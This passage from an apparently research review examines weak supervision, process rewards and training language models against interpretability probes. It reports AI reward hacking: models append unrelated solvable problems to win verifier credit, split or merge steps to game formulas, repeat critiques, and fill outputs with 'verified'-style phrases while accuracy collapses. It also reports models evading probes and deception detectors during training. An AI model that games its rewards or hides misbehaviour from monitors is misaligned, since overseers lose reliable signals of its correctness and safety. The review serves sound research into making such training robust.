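How quickly the training reward levels off may be a more useful sign. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, using very little data, noisy labels and rewards from the model itself. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight mathematics problems with true answers, its reward took 302 steps to level off and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward levelled off after 55 steps and the score rose by 10.8 points. The team concludes that models whose reward levels off quickly are mostly memorising.

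Before training, the best predictor of generalisation was whether a model's reasoning steps supported its answer, while the diversity of its outputs was a poor predictor. Teaching a Llama model to write explicit reasoning before this training allowed it to generalise under all three kinds of weak supervision, including rewards from the model itself. So starting with a better model may sometimes fix the problems caused by a bad reward.

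### What happens to the confidence trajectory

None of these experiments tracked confidence after each step in a collapsed model, but a short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose c_t is a perfectly calibrated reading of the probability that the model will end at a certain answer. It starts at c_0 and finishes at 1 or 0. Averaged over many traces,

Σ (c_t − c_(t−1))² = c_0 · (1 − c_0)

The squared shifts add up to 0.25 if c_0 is 0.5, but only 0.0099 if sharpening has raised c_0 to 0.99. A shift of 0.20 contributes 0.04 to this sum, so an average trace could contain as many as 6.25 shifts of that size before training, but no more than 0.25 afterwards. After training, a selector with a threshold of 0.20 would therefore select no step in at least three-quarters of the traces. A selector that always picks the largest shift would still return a step, but its choice would often be noise.

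Rollouts wouldn't reveal many pivotal steps in these traces either, because nearly every continuation ends at the same answer. A person would have to find any false statements in them.

Other measures of confidence may still vary. Forced-answer confidence could still rise during a long calculation, as in the earlier multiplication example. Lu and colleagues found that token-level self-certainty became more varied within each response during training. That variation isn't necessarily a useful signal, because self-certainty can differ widely between two tokens that are both practically certain.

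After this kind of training, selectors that look for uncertain tokens would probably find fewer of them. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the average token negative log-probability fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21. According to an explanation that He and colleagues cite, the training also suppresses the uncertain transition words that support reasoning. Methods such as EDU-PRM start new steps at these words, among other places.

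Training on true answers can also cause overconfidence, which *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues is a structural consequence of rewarding whole traces. But the effect can be much smaller than with certainty rewards. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, self-certainty rose from 23.8 to 24.5 with GRPO and to at least 30.6 with the certainty rewards.

### Splitting and merging steps

A separate PRM avoids one of these problems, because the way it scores doesn't change as the model trains. But the model can still learn to produce outputs that the PRM scores too highly. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models earned PRM scores above 0.9 on AIME problems while answering fewer than 4% correctly. It attributes 43% of the increase in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

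Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the *ScalePRM* verifier, which writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. Even when the reward was based on the verdict alone, the model learned to exploit it by ending its answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, it got a question about walking speed wrong, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −½ and received full marks. With two versions of the verifier, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. They fixed this by requiring a single final answer with nothing after it.

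Adding credit for steps created a different opening. One version of the reward was

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is "correct", otherwise 0)

The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, which made any faulty step a smaller share of the total. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. If two steps are wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95%.

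That adds only 0.02 to the reward, but a difference this small can matter a lot when all 16 attempts at a problem get the same verdict. Their rewards then differ only in the step term, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages.

Another version gave each step a reward of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps. In a ten-step solution, a correct step earns 0.1, but a single step that contains the whole solution can earn 1, so the model put everything into one step. The two formulas reward opposite behaviour, and neither behaviour improves the reasoning.

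These problems appeared when the team didn't penalise changes in the number of steps. The team could avoid them by adding such penalties or by rewarding only the final verdict. The verifier writes its judgements of individual steps before the verdict, so they still influence it.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a model to write critiques. In one run, the model repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, the team told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

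### Reducing the process reward over time

A step reward can encourage useful behaviour at first and too much of it later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers. One language model scored every turn the agent took, and the outcome reward came from automatic checks and a different language model. For each turn t, the training signal was

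advantage_t = outcome advantage + λ · process advantage_t

With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent inspected more footage and called more tools, and often ran out of budget before delivering an edit. This was mostly overuse of a sensible step, inspecting footage, rather than a trick.

The team then tried keeping λ at 0.5 for 20 updates and reducing it to zero over the next ten. "Fine Cut" in the table is the longest of the four editing tasks, in which the agent adds sound and transitions.

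| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Reducing the weight kept much of the benefit of the process reward and removed most of the harm. But nearly all the improvement over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, and the average scores on the other three tasks were 0.568 and 0.559. The team also chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so the same schedule might be too early or too late for another task.

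The approach could also suit rewards for confidence shifts, since these shifts are likely to be most informative before training has changed the model much, but this has not been tested.

### Telling the outcomes apart

One could save some solutions from before training and rescore them later to find out whether the model is exploiting the score or the score no longer tracks correctness. A fixed PRM will give the old solutions the same scores, so any new failures must come from the new outputs, and a format rule or length penalty may fix them. But the model's own confidence in the old solutions can change. If it is now as high for wrong solutions as for right ones, no format rule will help, and training needs an outside check or an earlier stopping point.

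Some rewards stay accurate enough for the model to improve. Rahman and colleagues' model, trained with the format rules and a reward for the verdict alone, averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on true answers. The lead was about the same when they averaged 16 attempts per problem. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the gain doesn't seem to be a quirk of Qwen models. But the verifier had 14 billion parameters and learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model may simply have benefited from better teachers.

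A model can sometimes reward itself accurately if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution and then judged whether the arithmetic was right. Around training step 200, these judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model solved correctly kept rising.

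An instruction-tuned version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two prompts for checking its work, so the method depends on the model being able to follow the checking instructions. The method also depends on the task, because adding up a few numbers is much easier than checking a long proof, where a model may miss the same mistake twice.

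## Does training on a probe's reading make the probe unreliable?

Training on a probe's reading can make the probe unreliable, depending on how the reading is used. In one student project, a correctness probe that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly stopped being useful once its score became the reward. Other uses of the same probe did not have this effect. A probe can also become less reliable when nobody trains on its reading, because ordinary training changes the activations it reads.

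The general worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. A probe learns from traces in which correctness goes together with other features, such as a tidy layout. As long as they go together, the probe's score is a good guide to correctness. But a model trained to raise the score can do so by reasoning better or just by producing a tidy layout, which is often easier.

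### Five roles for a probe

| Role | What the reading does | Does training favour a better reading for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the probe | Training changes the weights so that the activations themselves score better | Yes, through both activations and text |
| Reward | Responses that score well become more likely | Yes, through the text |
| Choosing data | The probe picks which examples or attempts to train on | Only through what it picks |
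| Baseline | Training subtracts the reading from the reward to reduce noise | No, if the reading doesn't depend on the response |
| Monitoring only | Nothing during training | No |

Sending gradients through a probe applies the most direct pressure. For a linear probe with score w · h, the gradient with respect to the activations h is w itself, so each update pushes the activations along w even if the words stay the same. When the score is only a reward, training treats it as a fixed number r attached to a finished response, and follows

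(r − b) · ∇ log P(response | question)

Using the probe's score as a reward makes high-scoring responses more likely, but it doesn't compute how the activations behind a given response could change to raise its score. The model can still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly.

The baseline b doesn't change the average update if it doesn't depend on the response. The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, so Σ b · ∇P = b · ∇1 = 0. A poor baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change the objective.

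With readings after every step, it is easy to turn a baseline into a target by accident. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) describes a standard way to compute advantages from such readings. Let c_t be the estimated chance of success after step t, and replace the last reading, c_T, with the actual reward r. The advantage of step t is

A_t = Σ_k λ^k · (c_(t+k) − c_(t+k−1)), for k from 0 to T − t

The terms in this sum are confidence shifts. If λ is 1, the readings in between cancel and A_t is r − c_(t−1). Since c_(t−1) is read before step t, it is only a baseline. If λ is 0, A_t is c_t − c_(t−1), and the step gets credit for anything that raises the next reading. If λ is 0.9 and ten more steps follow, the actual reward has a weight of 0.35 and the probe's later readings have a combined weight of 0.65.

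### One correctness probe in several roles

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried one correctness probe in several of these roles for a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts, from the activations at the end of the reasoning, whether the answer that follows will be correct. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, with rewards from an exact checker. A probe fitted before this training had an AUC of 0.90, and one fitted afterward had an AUC of 0.98, so rewarding correct answers made correctness easier to read from the activations.

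| Use of the probe | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of 16 finished attempts, no training | 67.0% | 54.9% for a single attempt |
| Only reward, starting from the model trained with the checker | 23.6% | 55.0% before |
| Only reward, starting from the model before that training | 7.3% | 29.0% before |
| Multiplied by the checker's reward | 61.1% | 58.3% with the checker alone |
| Picks the 4 of 8 attempts to train on | 59.8% | 58.3% with the checker alone |
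| Baseline | Not run | – |

Both runs that used the probe as the only reward ended in reward hacking. In the run that started from the better model, the probe's and checker's scores roughly agreed for 30 steps. By the end, the probe's average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checker's had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32. In the other run, the scores had moved far apart by step 20.

The probe had learned from traces in which correct solutions often contained phrases such as "step by step" and "verified". After the run that started from the weaker model, every response contained at least three of seven such phrases, compared with 15% of responses from the model trained with the checker. Given the numbers 58, 62, 68 and 89 and a target of 25, the model wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. No gradient passed through the probe in these runs, so blocking that gradient isn't enough to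 prevent reward hacking.

Multiplying the two scores prevents this. The checker gives a well-formed wrong answer 0.1, so the product can't exceed 0.1 however high the probe's score. Using the probe to pick attempts didn't lead to reward hacking either. The small accuracy gains from both methods could be due to chance, since neither is significant when the analysis counts one attempt per problem.

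Picking attempts also cut the average number of answers per response from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as a style of committing early and getting it right. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

The claim that the probe is safe as a baseline rests only on the theoretical argument that a baseline doesn't change the training objective. The team wrote the code for the comparison but didn't run it.

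They also report that the probe's direction began to influence the model after reward hacking. Adding that direction to the activations then raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points more than adding a random one, compared with 2.1 points before the hacking. This is weak evidence, because the test used about 100 cases and the gap was +4.1 and −5.2 points when the direction was added at two other strengths. All the reward runs used one small model and one puzzle, so larger models may behave differently.

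### A baseline in practice

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, trained models with a probe as the baseline. In their method, POISE, the model attempts each question twice. A linear probe estimates the model's success rate on the question from the activations and next-token entropy of one attempt. That estimate serves as the baseline for the other attempt, so the baseline is independent of the response being rewarded.

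Across 17 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% with POISE, 56.4% with only the other attempt's reward as the baseline, and 56.8% with a variant of GRPO that makes eight attempts per question. The pattern was similar for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The gains are modest, but they show that a probe can be used in training without ruining the training.

It matters a great deal that the baseline is independent of the response being scored. When the team took the baseline from the same attempt, the average score on mathematics fell from 50.1% to 40.7%. That version made only one attempt per question, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a version that also made one attempt and took its baseline from the question alone scored 47.5%. The likely reason is that subtracting a reading c of the same response makes the training signal r − c. This makes the probe a target again with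 the sign reversed, so among correct responses, training favours those with low readings.

The probe's estimates stayed about equally accurate throughout training when checked against eight rollouts per question. Choi and colleagues refitted the probe at every training step, so this doesn't show that a frozen probe would have stayed accurate.

### Goodfire's probe rewards

Goodfire, an interpretability company, had much more success than the Stanford project in using probes as rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them to reduce false factual claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. Probes flag a doubtful claim, the model corrects or retracts it, and further probes score the repair. That score is part of the reward in their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

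The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's own activations can't affect its reward. The method also multiplies the probe's score by a language model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

False claims fell by 58% in the headline result, which used the best of 32 repairs for each flagged claim. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting repairs as the model wrote, which influenced the text that followed, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The rewards for training cost about one-ninetieth as much as they would have if a language model that searches the web had produced them.

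After 360 training steps, the reward probes still identified good repairs about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. Goodfire's article *Features as Rewards* takes this as evidence that it was easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations. The comparison used a single random seed, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization could change the result.

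The Stanford runs also kept gradients out of the probe, so that can't explain the difference between the two projects. The Stanford team updated the copy of the model that their probe read to match the latest version, while Goodfire's copy stayed fixed, which may explain the difference. Goodfire's model was also about 24 times as large, and its extra ratings may have blocked easy ways to score well. Using a frozen copy protects the probe against changed activations, but the probe can still overrate text that only looks correct.

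### Probes for toxicity, harmfulness and honesty

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two ways of using a probe in training, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that replied to toxic comments. In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and the replies the probe scored least and most toxic became the preferred and rejected examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty whose gradients ran through the frozen probe.

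The last three columns give AUCs for detecting toxicity after training. "Held-out" probes existed before training but were not used in it, and "retrained" probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probe used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
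| Fine-tuning, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Detection still worked after preference training, and surprisingly it held up better when a probe chose the examples than when a text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. Fine-tuning with the penalty let the model partly evade the probe used in training, whose AUC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it. A retrained probe fully restored detection.

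These results come from one run per method. The difference between 35% and 38% is three replies out of 100, so the penalty may not have reduced toxicity at all. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If training lowers every score equally, the AUC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold misses more toxic replies. The team thinks something like this happened.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested stronger pressure by using probes as the only signal for the desired behaviour and backpropagating through them. A separate penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. Frozen probes failed as a training signal. Activations for both harmful and harmless responses moved to the "harmless" side of the probe's boundary, and the training loss reached zero while the model still complied with many harmful requests.

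Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmful compliance fell, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The team chose which checkpoint to report partly by its honesty score, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. The harmfulness training also had side effects. The models seldom refused outright, and often answered a different question or wrote garbled text.

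New linear probes could still detect both properties after training. For harmfulness, their AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. This is encouraging, but the main test used responses from a fixed dataset. It shows that a trained model still represents harmful text differently from harmless text when reading it, but doesn't show that a probe would detect the model's own misbehaviour.

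### Drift without any pressure

A frozen probe can become less reliable even if its score plays no part in training, because training still changes the activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes for four safety-related properties and then updated the models. Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered it that much in only 1% to 3% of cases.

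The information was usually still present but had moved, and retrained probes recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. A simpler repair did too. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training and that such a map restored them. But it describes a worse failure as well, in which even retrained probes lose accuracy because the information is gone.

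Reinforcement learning also causes drift. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked which features in a fixed set were active inside a model during training. The overlap with the features active in the starting model fell steadily from 1 to 0.72, and the largest changes were in the layers nearest the output. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that activations drifted with or without a penalty from a deception detector, and that training with the penalty could produce either honest models or deceptive ones that the detector missed.

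Training affects some probes more than others. In the Stanford project, a probe fitted before the 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning still had an AUC of 0.95 afterwards, 0.03 below that of a newly fitted probe. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied information such as a text's authorship, found that probes on the text itself changed little after post-training. The information at the position where the model forms its answer changed more, and in four of six model families it became harder to read there even with a new probe. A confidence probe that reads only the answer position may therefore be more fragile than one that reads the whole trace.

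Drift also affects shifts differently from levels. If training adds the same vector to every activation, a frozen linear probe's log-odds all change by the same constant, so the shifts stay the same. But if training rotates the direction that carries the signal by an angle θ, each measured shift shrinks by a factor of cos θ, to half its size at 60 degrees and to zero at 90. An alarm based on shifts would then go off less often, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

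### Which results apply to confidence probes

The Stanford project and POISE are the most relevant experiments because their probes predict whether answers are correct. The argument about baselines is mathematical and applies to any probe. Drift probably affects confidence probes too, but its size can't be estimated from probes for other properties, which varied widely in Duan's tests. The share of large drops ranged from 8% for a probe that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones to 57% for one that detected personal information.

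The toxicity and harmfulness results apply less well to confidence probes, whose labels go out of date as the model improves. A toxic reply is still toxic after the model changes, so a team can refit a toxicity probe on old labelled text, as the September 2026 experiments did. But a prefix that led to a correct answer 40% of the time might do so 70% of the time after the model improves, so refitting a confidence probe requires new attempts from the current model.

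It also matters what the confidence refers to. Rewarding a probe's confidence in the model's eventual answer would be another certainty reward, with the same risk of collapse. None of these training experiments rewarded shifts in confidence from one step to the next. The Stanford probe, for example, scored each response once, at the end of its reasoning.

Using confidence shifts to decide which steps people or rollouts should check is closest to choosing data. The labels still come from those people or rollouts, so the model can't be rewarded directly for a misleading probe reading. But if the model then trains on those labels, errors that the probe misses will be corrected less than errors it flags. Checking a random sample of unflagged steps would help reveal the missed errors.

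### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers think developers should keep interpretability out of training altogether. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" because developers need interpretability tools to detect when a model is misbehaving.

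The strongest argument that training on a probe makes it unreliable is that a test is only informative if nobody has trained on it. A developer who trains on a model's outputs can still check its written reasoning, and after that its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or the warnings may have stopped working, and there is no deeper level to check to find out which. A commenter on a post by interpretability researcher Neel Nanda adds that companies tend to assume a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

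Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs. Internals may be better for some purposes, such as training a model to do the right thing for the right reason. A probe also only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. Interpretability provides more than one test, so one kind of probe could fail while others keep working.

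Byrnes takes a position between the two. He agrees that the straightforward version of training on a probe's reading is a bad idea for language models, but defends research on systems in which the reward can't directly alter the representations that the probe reads. He later added a correction that if a bad behaviour arises by chance and the probe misses it, the reward will still reinforce it. The Stanford runs are a small example of this.

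The objection seems weaker for a correctness probe in mathematics, where reference answers provide a separate test. Nanda also expects less damage to auditing when developers use a model's internals to improve its abilities than to make it safe. But Yeung and Ramaswamy point out that developers are most tempted to use a probe as a reward on tasks that have no checker. Without a checker, the rise from 0.45 to 0.99 would have looked like a real improvement.

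The two sides also disagree about refitting the probe during training. Nanda worries that repeated refitting could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. In the September 2026 experiments, new probes at the best layer still detected harmfulness almost as well as before training. But when the team refitted the probe from scratch after every step, some later layers became harder to read, which partly supports his worry. The runs lasted at most 50 training steps, far fewer than a full reinforcement learning run.
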